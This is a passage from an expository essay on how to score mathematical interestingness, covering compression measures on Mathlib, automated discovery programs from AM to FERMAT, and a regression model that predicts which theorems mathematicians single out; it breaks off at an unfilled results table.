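The place-notation model predicts that written length stays flat while expanded length grows exponentially, and the models with ordered strings fit the data much less well. The fit still needs some interpretation. If every item in Mathlib acted like a power of ten, written length would be unrelated to expanded length, but each extra word or symbol goes with an expanded length about 1.3 times greater. Aksenov and colleagues suggest that some items act like powers of ten and others like ordinary numbers such as 347. They could not identify which items do most of the compressing, and they call this a deep open problem. They found little compression when they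 counted only definition-like items as names.

A dull construction can produce the same pattern. Let P₁ be "A and A", P₂ be "P₁ and P₁", and so on. Each definition has the same written length, but the expanded length doubles with each level, so P₃₀₀ stands for about 2 × 10⁹⁰ copies of A. Human mathematics may always be compressible, but compressibility alone can't distinguish it from constructions like this one.

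### Turning compression into a score

Aksenov and colleagues define two ratios for any item in a library. Reductive compression, which they call "taste", is the expanded length of the statement and proof together divided by their written length. Deductive compression, which they call "interest", is the written length of the proof divided by the written length of the statement.

For example, take the theorem "if a is even and b is even, then a + b is even", with invented lengths. The written statement has ten terms. Three are "even", which expands to five basic terms each time, and the other seven are basic, so the expanded statement has 3 × 5 + 7 = 22 terms. The written proof has 20 terms. Two refer to a lemma that expands to 40 basic terms each time, and the other 18 are basic, so the expanded proof has 2 × 40 + 18 = 98 terms.

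| | Written length | Expanded length |
|---|---|---|
| Statement | 10 | 22 |
| Proof | 20 | 98 |
| Total | 30 | 120 |

Reductive compression is 120/30 = 4 and deductive compression is 20/10 = 2. If the lemma expanded to 400 terms instead of 40, reductive compression would rise to 28, while deductive compression would stay at 2. A theorem can therefore have high reductive compression just because it uses deep concepts. In Mathlib, the fact that zero is an infinitesimal has a written length of 8 and an expanded length of 3.6 × 10³¹, so its reductive compression is about 4.5 × 10³⁰. Aksenov and colleagues admit that this measure could bias a program towards abstraction for its own sake, but they still think it could help a program detect whether it is exploring a promising region.

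Deductive compression is close to Barkeshli and colleagues' efficiency, except that it uses the proof in the library instead of the shortest possible one. Gangloff found that, in about two thirds of comparisons, a ratio of this kind ranks a theorem that people singled out above one that they didn't. But deductive compression ignores whether a theorem helps to prove anything else. Aksenov and colleagues therefore propose a third score modelled on PageRank, Google's method of ranking web pages by following links at random.

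An item's score is the share of time a walker spends on it while moving around the library. At each step, with probability α, the walker moves from the current item to one that the current item uses. Otherwise the walker jumps to a random item, favouring those with a high weighted average of the two compression ratios. Suppose two theorems have an average of 4 each, and both use a single lemma, which has an average of 1 and uses nothing. If α is 0.9 and the walker always jumps after reaching the lemma, the lemma scores 41/81, or 51%, and each theorem scores about 25%, because both theorems use the lemma.

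The same mechanism could send the walker to the fact that everything equals itself. Aksenov and colleagues expect that α will need tuning to keep the walker from spending all its time at the axioms or at the items with the highest compression. They leave comparing such measures with human judgments to future work.

Definitions need a different score, because they have no proofs. Barkeshli and colleagues take one from work on program synthesis, in which computers write programs from examples. The value of a definition is the amount it shortens the library, minus the length of the definition. If a 20-symbol expression occurs 50 times, replacing it with a one-symbol name saves 50 × 19 = 950 symbols. Subtracting 20 for the definition leaves a value of 930. Tappenden's property of being either a milkshake or Saturn would score badly, since mathematicians have no use for it. In 1800, though, the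 score for the Legendre symbol would have counted only the uses known by then.

### Compressing what nobody has proved yet

Bengio and Whitammer (2024), in *Machine learning and information theory concepts towards an AI Mathematician*, try to give credit for future uses. They suggest that a good library compresses the set of all provable statements, just as a good scientific theory compresses many observations. The library should be short, and a program should be able to derive many provable statements from it in at most k steps, including statements nobody has proved yet. A new theorem is useful if adding it improves this compression. An ugly variant of a known theorem isn't useful if it is no shorter and doesn't help to prove more. Joining a hundred theorems with "and" doesn't help either, because the result is about as long as the hundred separate theorems.

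Their proposal also covers surprise, which Hardy admired and which seemed to require a human reader. They measure it against the program's own predictions. If the program gave a theorem a 1% chance of being true and then finds a proof, it gains −log₂(0.01), or about 6.6 bits of information. Before looking for a proof, it can calculate the expected gain from learning whether the statement is true, which is one bit if it puts the probability at 50% but only 0.08 bits at 99%. They suggest that useful theorems may also be surprising ones. Surprise is not enough by itself, since finding out whether some very remote digit of π is even would also have an expected gain of one bit.

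Bengio and Whitammer want an objective that needs no human labels of interest, but their proposal still relies on people at several points. They assume that humans determine the logic and axioms, and they think it is probably a good idea to begin by training on theorems that people find interesting. The phrase "many provable statements" raises a more serious problem, because nearly all provable statements are junk, such as strings of statements joined by "and". A library could do well by making junk easy to derive, so the program needs a way to measure which statements matter most. For a related test of whether a learner can guess what is provable, they suggest statements held back from Mathlib or chosen for their teaching value, both of which people selected.

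They also concede that nobody can compute their objective directly. They propose looking instead at how and how often theorems are used. This brings back the problem of separating important theorems from facts like "everything equals itself".

### Short statements with enormous proofs

Scores that divide proof length by statement length have a known counterexample, for which Aksenov and colleagues thank the logician Sam Buss. It is the statement that a certain formal system has no proof of 0 = 1 with fewer than k symbols, where k is a large number. This means that the system is consistent as far as proofs of that size go. The statement can be very short, because mathematicians have brief names for huge numbers. But Pavel Pudlák proved that when a sufficiently rich and consistent system proves this statement about itself, the proof must have at least √k symbols, up to a constant factor, whatever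 definitions the system uses.

For k = 10¹⁰⁰, the statement fits on one line and the shortest proof has around 10⁵⁰ symbols. Aksenov and colleagues then let k be a value of the Busy Beaver function, which eventually outgrows every function a computer can calculate. The ratio now exceeds that of any theorem mathematicians have admired. Yet they think few people would find such a theorem interesting by itself, because it belongs to an endless family of similar theorems that differ only in k.

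A program that had to write out the proof could never get a high ratio from k = 10¹⁰⁰. But when k is a trillion, the bound is only around a million symbols, which a computer can handle easily, so a program that maximized this ratio might spend its time on facts of this kind. The PageRank-style score only partly solves this problem. Other theorems would rarely use these facts, but the walker would keep jumping to them because of their high compression.

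Mathematicians avoid this trap by seeing that one general theorem covers the whole family. Pudlák's bound is much more interesting than any single statement it applies to. An intrinsic measure might capture this by giving a low score to a statement that resembles many others, though the designer would then have to define resemblance.

### A library that people selected

Most of the evidence for the compression theory comes from Mathlib, a library whose contents people chose. According to *A Lean formalisation of the disproof of Ramaekers's conjecture* (2026), at least two maintainers must review every contribution, and the library has the vague aim of covering university-level mathematics. Some people who submit AI-assisted work don't know what the maintainers value. *Studying proof data with proof theory* (2026) compares OpenAI's proofs with Mathlib and warns that Mathlib alone can't reveal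 the intrinsic properties of proofs, because it has a house style and covers some areas much more heavily than others.

Mathlib's compressibility therefore has at least two possible explanations. Mathematics may contain special compressible regions that people have discovered, or people may compress whatever they work on and leave out what they can't compress. The written length is probably flat largely because of how people write. Aksenov and colleagues say this flatness is unsurprising, since people tend to split up definitions and proofs that get too long. They also acknowledge that Lean's logic and contributors' choices shaped the library.

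Even a perfect match between Mathlib and the theory would show only that the mathematics people keep is compressible. To show that compression could find this mathematics unaided, researchers would have to start a program from axioms and see what mathematics it reaches, or at least compare Mathlib with formal mathematics that people did not select. Barkeshli and colleagues propose a similar test, in which AI systems would explore a small region just outside human mathematics and researchers would check whether the statements there differ in length and compressibility from those in human mathematics.

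### Does the rest of formal mathematics resist compression?

Without such a comparison, the claim that most of formal mathematics can't be compressed rests on theory. Aksenov and colleagues consider theorems stating that no way of setting a logical formula's variables to true or false makes the formula true. They say experts believe that the shortest proof for a typical formula is exponentially long, because one essentially has to check every setting. A formula with 100 variables has about 10³⁰ settings. They add that if definitions could radically shorten such proofs, this would contradict the assumption that P ≠ NP.

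That assumption is too weak for the conclusion. P is the class of yes-or-no questions that a program can answer quickly, and NP is the class in which every "yes" has a short proof that a program can check quickly. Whether a formula has a solution is a question in NP, because the solution itself is the proof. coNP is the class in which every "no" has such a proof. If every formula without a solution had a short proof that it has none, NP would equal coNP. As far as anyone knows, NP could equal coNP even if P ≠ NP. Short proofs would then always exist, but programs would have no quick way to find them.

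Aksenov and colleagues' claim is about which proofs exist, so the argument needs the stronger assumption that NP ≠ coNP, which most complexity theorists also believe. Even that guarantees only that some formulas without solutions lack short proofs that they have none, so a claim about typical formulas needs a further assumption. P ≠ NP does imply that no program can quickly find short proofs for all formulas without solutions, and this may matter just as much for a program exploring mathematics.

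Barkeshli and colleagues point out that logicians don't know whether definitions can shorten proofs by more than a polynomial factor even in propositional logic, the simplest case, which deals only with connectives such as "and" and "not". The idea that definitions make human mathematics special is plausible, and Mathlib's 10¹⁰⁴ illustrates it, but nobody has proved that the rest of formal mathematics lacks this advantage.

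### What a designer still has to choose

An intrinsic measure uses no data about people, but a person must still choose its axioms and rules of deduction. That choice can greatly affect the scores. Barkeshli and colleagues note that two systems can prove the same statements but differ so much in the lengths of their proofs that no computable function bounds the difference. A theorem that looks deep in one system might therefore look easy in another.

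The ratios also depend on the choice of basic symbols, because making "prime" a basic symbol shortens theorems about primes. One possible remedy is to use Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given text, because changing the programming language alters it by at most a constant. Barkeshli and colleagues consider a version of efficiency based on this idea. However, the constant can be larger than the statement of a short theorem, and no program can calculate Kolmogorov complexity in general.

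The designer has to choose a unit of length, how deep to search, how many steps k to allow and how to weight the two compression ratios. Aksenov and colleagues measured length by counting words and symbols in the source text. They decided against counting the references in Lean's internal version of each proof because Lean's automated proof methods produce many references to basic facts, and with that count the relationship between written and expanded length levelled off for some items.

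None of these decisions has to give the program a model of people. A designer who picks standard axioms and a round number for k gives the program almost no information about what mathematicians admire. But if the designer keeps adjusting the weights until the program ranks famous theorems first, the weights crudely predict human judgments. The program then contains a small model of people, even though it was never given data about them.

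## Programs that form their own concepts and conjectures

Since the 1970s researchers have built programs that invent their own concepts and conjectures. Such a program needs starting material, a way to propose something new, and a score for interestingness. People can influence all of these, steer the program during a run, or discard its duller results afterwards. Colton, Bundy and Walsh, in *On The Notion Of Interestingness In Automated Mathematical Discovery*, survey five of the early programs. They note that a program often has to score a new concept immediately, whereas mathematicians may take much longer to find out whether a concept is interesting.

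### AM and its user

Douglas Lenat's program AM, from 1976, started with 115 elementary concepts, such as sets. It stored each concept as a form with 25 fields, such as its definition, examples and related conjectures. AM worked from a list of up to 4,000 tasks, such as filling in a particular field, and always did the highest-scoring task next. Lenat's hand-written rules carried out the tasks, added new tasks and concepts, and supplied the scores. Colton and colleagues count 242 of these rules, while *Learning Interestingness in Automated Mathematical Theory Formation* gives 243.

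Some of the rules describe a recognizable kind of taste. A concept becomes more interesting if AM derives it in more than one way, or if all its examples share a rare property. It becomes dull if several searches turn up few examples. With rules like these, AM rediscovered prime numbers, Goldbach's conjecture, and the theorem that every whole number above 1 has a unique factorization into primes.

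However, AM had help from its user, who could interrupt at any time to mark a concept as interesting by naming it. This mattered because AM could invent only about 170 concepts, which left little room for wrong turns. Of the 43 rules for scoring a concept's interest, 33 passed on interest from somewhere else, so AM tended to build its theory around the concepts the user had named. If Lenat named division, AM became much more likely to find the function that counts a number's divisors, and then the primes, which have exactly two. Lenat wrote that users could "kick AM in one direction or another". Other researchers later criticized both AM's methods and the accuracy of Lenat's account of them, and he replied. It is hard to tell from the published record how much of AM's taste came from its rules and how much from Lenat's interventions.

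### Graffiti and two programs with less guidance

Siemion Fajtlowicz's program Graffiti has been much more useful to mathematicians. It works mainly in graph theory, where a graph is a set of nodes joined by edges. Fajtlowicz gives it a collection of graphs and a list of invariants, which are numbers that describe a graph, such as the largest number of edges at any node. When one sum of invariants is no larger than another for every stored graph, Graffiti conjectures that this holds for all graphs.

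One of its conjectures states that

chromatic number + radius ≤ maximum degree + number of nodes with that degree

The chromatic number is the fewest colours needed to colour the nodes so that no edge joins two nodes of the same colour. The radius is the smallest number of steps within which some node can reach all the others. The degree of a node is the number of edges that meet at it. For a triangle, the conjecture gives 3 + 1 ≤ 2 + 3.

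Graffiti filters its conjectures with two tests. One discards obvious statements, such as "an invariant is at most itself plus one." The other, the dalmatian test, keeps a conjecture only if, for at least one stored graph, it gives a tighter limit than all earlier conjectures about the same invariant. Suppose Graffiti has already conjectured that the chromatic number is at most the number of nodes. The conjecture that it is at most the maximum degree plus one would pass, because it lowers the limit from 4 to 3 for a chain of four nodes. The conjecture that it is at most the number of nodes plus the radius would fail, because this limit is never lower than the old one.

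More than 60 papers in graph theory investigate Graffiti's conjectures, although neither of its tests depends on what graph theorists want to know. The dalmatian test compares a conjecture only with Graffiti's earlier output. Much of the credit belongs to Fajtlowicz, who chose invariants that graph theorists already cared about. Many of these are slow to compute, so almost any bound on them is helpful. He also set aside conjectures that he could easily prove and sent promising ones to interested colleagues.

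Two other programs in the survey relied less on the user. Susan Epstein's GT needed only the concept of a graph to reinvent properties such as being a tree. Given some properties, it could also conjecture that a graph is a tree exactly when it is connected and has no cycles. But Epstein had carefully designed GT's format for storing properties and had proved that 42 classically interesting concepts would fit it. A geometry program by Rajiv Bagai and colleagues started from an empty diagram and added one point or relation at a time, using a theorem prover to check whether the result was impossible to draw. Its user had almost no influence on the search. The program rediscovered Euclid's parallel postulate, but Colton and colleagues credit neither program with any new mathematics.

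### HR and its measures

Colton's own program, HR, needs only the three axioms that define a group to start working in group theory, which studies operations that behave somewhat like addition or multiplication. HR stores each concept as a table of examples and uses ten production rules to turn old tables into new ones, for instance by combining two tables or by listing everything that a table leaves out. If a new table matches an old one, HR conjectures that the two concepts are equivalent. For example, it might conjecture that the elements satisfying a ∗ a = a are the same as the identity elements, which leave everything they multiply unchanged. HR then uses one program to look for a proof and, if that fails, another to look for a counterexample. It adds any counterexample to its data and recalculates its tables and scores.

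HR can often turn a single concept into about 20 new ones, and it can combine any two concepts into a third, so it needs a score to limit the search. It calculates a weighted sum of several measures, and the user sets the weights. FERMAT, a 2025 system described below, has its own versions of five of HR's measures:

| Measure | What a high score is meant to reward |
|---|---|
| Novelty | Dividing the examples in a way that few other concepts do |
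| Parsimony | A compact description |
| Productivity | Use in building many later concepts |
| Applicability | Covering a large share of the known objects |
| Comprehensibility | A short construction |

Applicability is easy to calculate. Of the integers from 1 to 20, eight are prime (2, 3, 5, 7, 11, 13, 17 and 19) and ten are even. "Prime" therefore scores 8/20 = 0.4 and "even" scores 10/20 = 0.5. A program that ranked concepts only by applicability would give the highest rank to a property that every number has, such as being equal to itself.

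Colton and colleagues make a concept's novelty inversely proportional to the number of concepts in the program that divide the numbers in the same way. Suppose the program has "divisible by 2", "twice some whole number", "prime" and "square", and applies them to the numbers from 1 to 20. The first two both divide these numbers into even and odd, so each scores 1/2. "Prime" and "square" each divide them in a way that no other concept does, so each scores 1.

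The formula for novelty printed in *Learning Interestingness in Automated Mathematical Theory Formation* instead rewards repetition. It scores a concept by the share of all concepts that have the same examples, which is 1/4 for "prime" and 2/4 for "even". If FERMAT's experiments used the formula as printed, their poor results for novelty are not evidence against HR's measure.

FERMAT also measures parsimony differently from HR. In HR, a concept's score falls as its table gets larger, so "prime", with eight rows, scores higher than "even", with ten. FERMAT instead counts a concept's inputs and outputs, which gives the two concepts the same score.

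Two programs can use the same measure and still rate a concept in opposite ways. Colton and colleagues give the example of even primes. One program might rate this concept as uninteresting because it has only one example, while another might rate it as interesting because it leads to the conjecture that 2 is the only even prime.

HR's greatest success at the time of the survey was finding 14 interesting sequences that were missing from an online encyclopedia of number sequences. Someone had already defined one of them in 1990, but Colton and colleagues believed the others were new. HR also found theorems about these sequences. One is that if a number's divisors add up to a prime, it has a prime number of divisors. For example, the three divisors of 9 (1, 3 and 9) add up to 13. A new sequence with a neat theorem could still be far from what Hardy meant by serious mathematics.

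### Minimo and conjectures it can barely prove

*Learning Formal Mathematics From Intrinsic Motivation* (2024), by Gabriel Poesia and three colleagues, presents Minimo, a program with no hand-written rules about which concepts are interesting. Minimo starts with a language model that has random parameters and no training on human mathematics, along with the axioms of propositional logic, arithmetic or group theory. The model learns to propose conjectures and to guide the search for proofs. Minimo allows only well-formed statements, so even the untrained model can propose conjectures, though many of them may be false.

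Minimo runs for five rounds of 200 conjectures each. When it finds a proof, it checks the probability its model assigned to that proof. It labels a conjecture as hard if its proof is among the 10% least likely of the proofs found in that round. It then trains on the results and tries to propose more hard conjectures in the next round. Because the prover also improves, a conjecture that was hard at first may soon be easy, so Minimo has to keep finding harder ones.

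This worked in the sense that the proofs grew longer from round to round. Poesia and colleagues used human theorems only for testing, not for training. They took 35 from a logic textbook by Stephen Kleene and ten from the Natural Number Game, an online tutorial in formal proof.

However, the harder conjectures were mostly just longer ones. Minimo also cannot introduce definitions or reuse its theorems as lemmas, so it could never invent anything like the Legendre symbol. Its score is a form of intrinsic motivation, in which a learning program receives an internal reward in addition to any reward for solving the problem. Gangloff objects that such rewards depend only on the program and its history, so they don't indicate what people would find worth pursuing. For example, a conjecture that Minimo can barely prove may be a good exercise for the program but not interest people.

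### Rewarding usefulness

Later systems have tried to reward usefulness as well as difficulty. *Usefulness-Driven Learning of Formal Mathematics* (Kasriel and colleagues, 2025) describes UseFor, which adds a test of usefulness to Minimo's training. UseFor rewards a theorem if later proofs reuse it and if it makes other proofs more likely to succeed. Neither criterion involves people, but the researchers also asked a language model trained on human text whether the theorems looked useful.

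In *Self-Supervised Theorem Discovery in a Formal Axiomatic System*, Ota, Osa and Harada (2026) trained an agent without human involvement and measured usefulness more directly. The agent works in propositional logic with three axioms and one rule of deduction, which derives Y from X and "X implies Y". At each step, it can write down one of the axioms or apply the rule. Whenever it reaches a theorem, it learns from the steps that led there and adds the theorem to its list of goals, even if it was trying to prove something else.

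The agent then picks some of these theorems to keep as lemmas. It first removes special cases. "A implies A" covers "(A implies B) implies (A implies B)", for example, so it drops the longer statement. It ranks the rest by how hard they are to prove again, using the estimate

(m + 1) / (n + 2)

where n is the number of times the agent has aimed for the theorem and m is the number of times it succeeded. A theorem with one success in eight attempts scores 2/10 = 0.2. A theorem that the agent has tried only once, without success, scores 1/3, so it has lower priority until there is more evidence that it is hard. The theorems with the lowest scores become new actions, which the agent can use in a single step.

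After six generations the agent had found tens of thousands of theorems and kept 38 of them as lemmas. It had also proved 30% of 30 problems adapted from Kleene's book, which it had not seen in training. OpenAI's GPT-5, at its highest setting, proved about 23% in the same system. Giving GPT-5 the 38 lemmas raised its success rate, which is good evidence that they are useful to systems other than the agent that found them.

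Some of the lemmas are also familiar to people. One states that "not A" implies "A implies B", or in other words that anything follows from a contradiction. Another is

(A → (B → C)) → (D → ((A → B) → (A → C)))

which is one of the three axioms with an irrelevant assumption D inserted in the middle. GPT-5 needed both lemmas to prove that A implies "not A implies B". It is hard to imagine a logician choosing the lemma with D for its own sake, since its main use is to get around the awkwardness of this particular proof system. So a theorem can be very useful in proofs without being interesting to people. The experiment covers only propositional logic, and Ota and colleagues leave richer subjects for future work.

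*Direct cognition problem* (2026) groups this agent with Minimo because both create their own targets. The paper's own generator has no such targets and just keeps deducing. The paper then checks how many additional human statements the generator covers. All three projects need human mathematics at the end to tell whether the program has reached anything that people recognize.

### How FERMAT builds a theory

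FERMAT can form definitions, which Minimo cannot. George Tsoukalas and colleagues introduced it in *Learning Interestingness in Automated Mathematical Theory Formation*. It is an environment for testing different ways of choosing what to do next, and it works mainly in elementary number theory and finite fields, which are number systems with finitely many elements.

FERMAT stores its theory as a knowledge graph. The nodes are definitions, conjectures and theorems, and an edge links two nodes if FERMAT used one to construct the other. Each node holds a symbolic statement, a short program that can test particular numbers, and lists of known examples and non-examples. At each step FERMAT applies an action to what is already in the graph.

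Nine kinds of action produce definitions, mostly in the style of HR. With zero, the successor function that adds one, and equality, FERMAT can proceed like this:

1. Repeating the successor function gives addition.
2. Repeating addition, starting from zero, gives multiplication.
3. Setting the two inputs of addition equal gives doubling.
4. Asking whether some number doubles to n gives the definition of "n is even".

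FERMAT has four further kinds of action, which produce conjectures. It can propose that one property implies another, that two definitions are equivalent, that nothing has a certain property, or that only the things on a particular finite list have it. For number theory, it passes the conjecture to Z3, an automatic theorem prover, which has two seconds to prove or disprove it. A few hand-written rules block especially pointless steps, such as negating a property twice.

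Tsoukalas and colleagues drew up a list of 180 definitions, theorems and conjectures in number theory, and another of 67 for a field with 27 elements. FERMAT earns a reward of 1 for producing a listed item and 0 for anything else. Most of the 180 number theory items come from *104 Number Theory Problems*, a book based on the training of the United States team for the International Mathematical Olympiad, and the rest are famous conjectures such as Goldbach's.

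### Evolving the score

Most actions bring no reward, so FERMAT needs an interestingness score to guide it between rewards. A short Python program computes this score from a node and the current graph. FERMAT uses the score to sample promising definitions, tries a random selection of the actions that apply to them, and scores the results. It then chooses an action at random, favouring those whose results scored highly.

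Tsoukalas and colleagues developed a method called EvoAbstract to find a good scoring program. It works by a kind of artificial evolution:

1. The language model GPT-4o-mini reads some of the best scoring programs so far and writes new ones.
2. Each new program guides FERMAT through 16 runs, and the average number of listed items found becomes its fitness.
3. Every eight rounds, the language model also looks for useful pieces of code in the best programs and saves them in a library for later programs to use.

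The process runs for 64 rounds with four separate populations, which help keep the programs varied. The researchers also ran it without the library, which makes it essentially FunSearch, an earlier method.

They compared the results with random choice, with HR's measures, and with 64 scoring programs that the larger model GPT-4o wrote without any feedback. The arithmetic start gives FERMAT addition, multiplication, divisibility and a few other basics, while the successor start gives it only zero, the successor function and equality. The figures are the average numbers of listed items that FERMAT found in a one-minute run:

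| What guides the search | Arithmetic start | Successor start | Field of 27 elements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 4.44 | 4.68 | 2.33 |
| Comprehensibility | 8.55 | 8.23 | 5.38 |
| GPT-4o programs, average | 6.46 | 5.26 | 2.36 |
| GPT-4o programs, best | 9.45 | 8.21 | 3.50 |
| FunSearch | 22.41 | 10.23 | 11.34 |
| EvoAbstract | 23.98 | 9.62 | 9.82 |

Comprehensibility, which is 1 divided by the number of construction steps, was the best of HR's measures. From the arithmetic start, FERMAT can define "even" in one step by fixing the divisor at 2, so "even" scores 1. "Prime" takes at least two steps, such as counting a number's divisors and then requiring the count to be 2, so it scores at most 1/2. Many of the listed items are simple, and a preference for short constructions finds some of them. This preference works less well for complicated items because the number of possible constructions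 grows quickly with their length.

Evolution clearly helped, especially from the arithmetic start, but the benefit of the library is doubtful. From that start, EvoAbstract beat FunSearch by only 1.57 items. Its results had a standard deviation of 10.50 over four runs, compared with 2.68 for FunSearch, so the lead could easily be chance. FunSearch did better from both other starting points. Tsoukalas and colleagues found that EvoAbstract often improved faster at first but then stopped improving, because the language model kept reusing the saved code and produced less varied programs.

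The comparison with HR's measures is also a little unfair. Evolution kept the scoring programs that found the most items on the list, and the researchers then judged those programs by the same list. Nobody had tuned HR's comprehensibility measure to that list. One of Barkeshli and colleagues' criteria for a discovery system is that independent evidence should support its choice of discoveries. A list of items not used in the evolution would have been a better test.

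The list deliberately includes some concepts in several forms, such as two definitions of "even", so that FERMAT gets credit whichever form it finds. The 24 items found in an average run, about 13% of the list, may therefore amount to fewer than 24 ideas.

### What FERMAT failed to find

FERMAT reached addition, multiplication, divisibility and the function that counts divisors when it started from successor. It also reached powers and primes when it started from arithmetic. Equality is useful early on, when FERMAT has little else to build with, but even the best scoring programs scored it far too highly, which led to many redundant or empty statements. Equality may have scored so highly partly because the learned programs tend to reward nodes with many connections. Citation counts in Mathlib have a similar weakness.

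FERMAT also found few of the conjectures on the list. Tsoukalas and colleagues suggest that there are fewer correct ways to state a conjecture than to build a definition. In the field of 27 elements, for example, adding three copies of any element gives zero. FERMAT defined the function that adds three copies of an element but never conjectured that the result is always zero, which would have taken further steps.

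Primes were a bottleneck because many of the more advanced items depend on them. By the time FERMAT discovered primes, its graph had grown so large that it rarely tried the valuable actions involving them. The graph was large partly because FERMAT stored equivalent definitions separately. Checking all the definitions for equivalence would have helped, but Z3 took too long to do this as the theory grew.

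### Where people's choices enter FERMAT

People's choices enter FERMAT's interestingness score in two ways. The reward depends on the 180 items, which people had already selected for a book or made famous. The language model that writes the scoring programs also learned from human text, so it may have absorbed some human ideas about what makes mathematics interesting.

The reward seems to matter more. GPT-4o was explicitly asked for a score that picks out entities with features "mathematicians would find interesting", but without feedback its 64 programs found an average of only 6.46 listed items when starting from arithmetic, and the best of them averaged 9.45. The smaller GPT-4o-mini did far better when evolution selected its programs by how many listed items they found. The language model was still needed to write and vary the programs, and nobody has tested how well the method would work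 with random changes to the code instead.

The evolved programs contain no obvious trace of people. The best one from the successor start adds up terms for properties such as a node's depth, age and connections, and gives the largest weight, 0.2, to a count of the node's ancestors and descendants. Evolution chose this combination because it led to items on the list, which makes the program a small model of people, even though it looks like an intrinsic measure because it uses only facts about the graph.

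The names in the code can also be misleading. One term, called "uniqueness score", starts by removing a concept's non-examples from its examples, which changes nothing because no number is both. The score is therefore n/(n+1), where n is the number of examples, so a concept with eight examples gets 8/9 no matter how many other concepts have the same examples.

Because the list is fixed, FERMAT earns no reward for an important concept that isn't on it. This is acceptable in a test of whether a program can retrace human mathematics, but it would be a serious problem for new research, because a list compiled in Legendre's day would not have included the Artin symbol. Rewarding compression instead would remove the human choice of which concepts to list but bring back the problems of intrinsic measures.

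Minimo and the agent built by Ota and colleagues use much less human input than the early programs did, but FERMAT brings some of it back to reach concepts that people recognize. Human input has therefore not declined steadily since AM.

| System | Starts from | Main basis for its choices | Where people's choices enter |
|---|---|---|---|
| AM | 115 concepts | Rules about examples, derivations and related concepts | Lenat wrote the concepts and about 240 rules, and the user named favourite concepts during the run |
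| Graffiti | Stored graphs and well-known invariants | Whether a conjecture improves on earlier ones | Fajtlowicz chose the invariants, removed easy conjectures and passed on promising ones |
| HR | Axioms or a few basic concepts | Weighted sum of measures such as novelty and parsimony | Designers wrote the rules and measures, and the user set the weights |
| Minimo | Axioms and an untrained model | How unlikely its own proof was | Researchers chose the axioms and the definition of "hard", and used human theorems as a test |
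| UseFor | Minimo's setting | Reuse in later proofs and help in finding them | Researchers chose the criteria, and a language model judged the results |
| Ota and colleagues' agent | Three axioms and one rule | Generality and difficulty of proving again | Researchers chose the logic and criteria, and used human problems as a test |
| FERMAT with EvoAbstract | A few basic definitions | An evolved scoring program | A human-made list supplied the reward, a language model trained on human text wrote the scores, and researchers chose the actions |

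## Predicting which results mathematicians single out

FERMAT's scoring programs evolved to reproduce a list that people had already made. Gangloff learns from people more directly, by fitting a model to mathematicians' recorded choices and testing it on choices not used in the fitting. The model weights several properties of a theorem, such as the length of its proof, so that the theorems people singled out rank above the rest. Because these weights predict human judgments, they are a model of people, but one made up of only about fifteen numbers.

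### Three records of choice

The study covers 237,115 theorems in Mathlib. Gangloff did not ask anyone to rate them, because a survey would be small and would record opinions given in answer to a researcher's question. Mathlib already contains decisions that mathematicians made for their own purposes, and three labels record them:

| Label | Who chooses | A theorem has the label if |
|---|---|---|
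| Marked | The contributors who write a file | The file's documentation lists it among the main results |
| Listed | Curators | It appears on one of four lists, such as Wiedijk's 100 famous theorems or the topics of an undergraduate curriculum |
| Named | The wider community | Its description calls it by a name, such as "Fermat's little theorem" |

There are 3,205 marked theorems. The Lean community's *Library Style Guidelines* give a sample file whose opening comment lists a few theorems under the heading "Main results", with a short description of each. But the community's *Documentation style* makes this section optional, so an important theorem may be unmarked because its file has no list. The named label, with 1,684 theorems, is noisy in another way, because it also matches phrases like "Key technical lemma". Gangloff got much the same results from the 1,098 theorems named after people.

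The three labels barely overlap. For any two of them, only 3% to 10% of the theorems with either label have both. A pattern that appears in all three is therefore unlikely to come from the habits of one group.

To treat the labels as evidence of interest, Gangloff assumes that the more interesting a group finds a theorem, the more likely the group is to single it out. This is only roughly true. A well-known author's theorem attracts more attention than an equally interesting one by an obscure author, and a curriculum may include a result because it is easy to teach. The model has no information about authors or dates, so Gangloff expects such distortions to act mostly as noise. Gangloff does not count fashion as a distortion, arguing that it changes what people value before it changes what they single out. Thurston's account of foliations suggests that fashion can distort the labels too,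 since mathematicians left that subject partly because they saw little credit to be gained there.

### Turning properties into a score

The model uses fifteen properties that a program can calculate as soon as somebody has stated and proved the theorem. The main ones are:

- **Dependency height:** the longest chain of earlier results on which the theorem rests.
- **Proof/statement ratio:** the length of the proof divided by the length of the statement.
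- **Spread over subfields:** how evenly the results that the theorem uses are divided among areas of mathematics. If all of them come from algebra, the value is 0. If half come from algebra and half from topology, it is 1 bit.
- **Novelty:** how much the statement differs from the most similar earlier one.
- **Surprisal:** how improbable a language model finds the text of the statement, with the theorem's name hidden.

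Other properties are the number of hypotheses in the theorem and the number of different kinds of argument. A separate group measures later use, such as how many later proofs rely on the theorem.

Gangloff converts each measurement to a percentile within the theorem's subfield. Otherwise a subfield with unusually long proofs could score highly throughout. The score is then a weighted sum,

I(x) = w₁φ₁(x) + w₂φ₂(x) + … + w₁₅φ₁₅(x)

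where φ₁(x) to φ₁₅(x) are the percentiles for theorem x and w₁ to w₁₅ are the weights. A standard method called logistic regression finds weights that give the labelled theorems high scores. Gangloff fits the weights on four fifths of the files and tests them on the remaining fifth, rotating until every file has served as a test.

AUROC measures how well the scores rank the theorems. Suppose there are only two properties, with a weight of 2 for height and 1 for the ratio, and six theorems with these invented percentiles (written as fractions):

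| Theorem | Marked? | Height | Ratio | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | 0.9 | 0.6 | 2.4 |
| B | Yes | 0.5 | 0.7 | 1.7 |
| C | No | 0.8 | 0.3 | 1.9 |
| D | No | 0.7 | 0.4 | 1.8 |
| E | No | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| F | No | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 |

Pairing each marked theorem with each unmarked one gives eight pairs. A scores higher than all four unmarked theorems, while B scores higher than only E and F. The ranking is right in six of the eight pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Random scores would give about 0.5.

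A high AUROC does not guarantee a useful reading list when the chosen items are rare. In *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015) warn that ROC curves, from which AUROC is calculated, can mislead in such cases. Only one Mathlib theorem in 74 is marked as a main result. With an AUROC of about 0.78, a program might set a cut-off that catches 70% of the marked theorems and 28% of the others. It would then select about 2,200 marked theorems and 65,000 unmarked ones, so about one selection in 30 would be a main result, compared with one in 74 if it chose at random.

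### What predicts the choices

Gangloff compared the full model with single properties, with later usage and with a language-model judge. These are the AUROCs, calculated within each subfield and then averaged:

| Basis for the ranking | Marked | Listed | Named |
|---|---|---|---|
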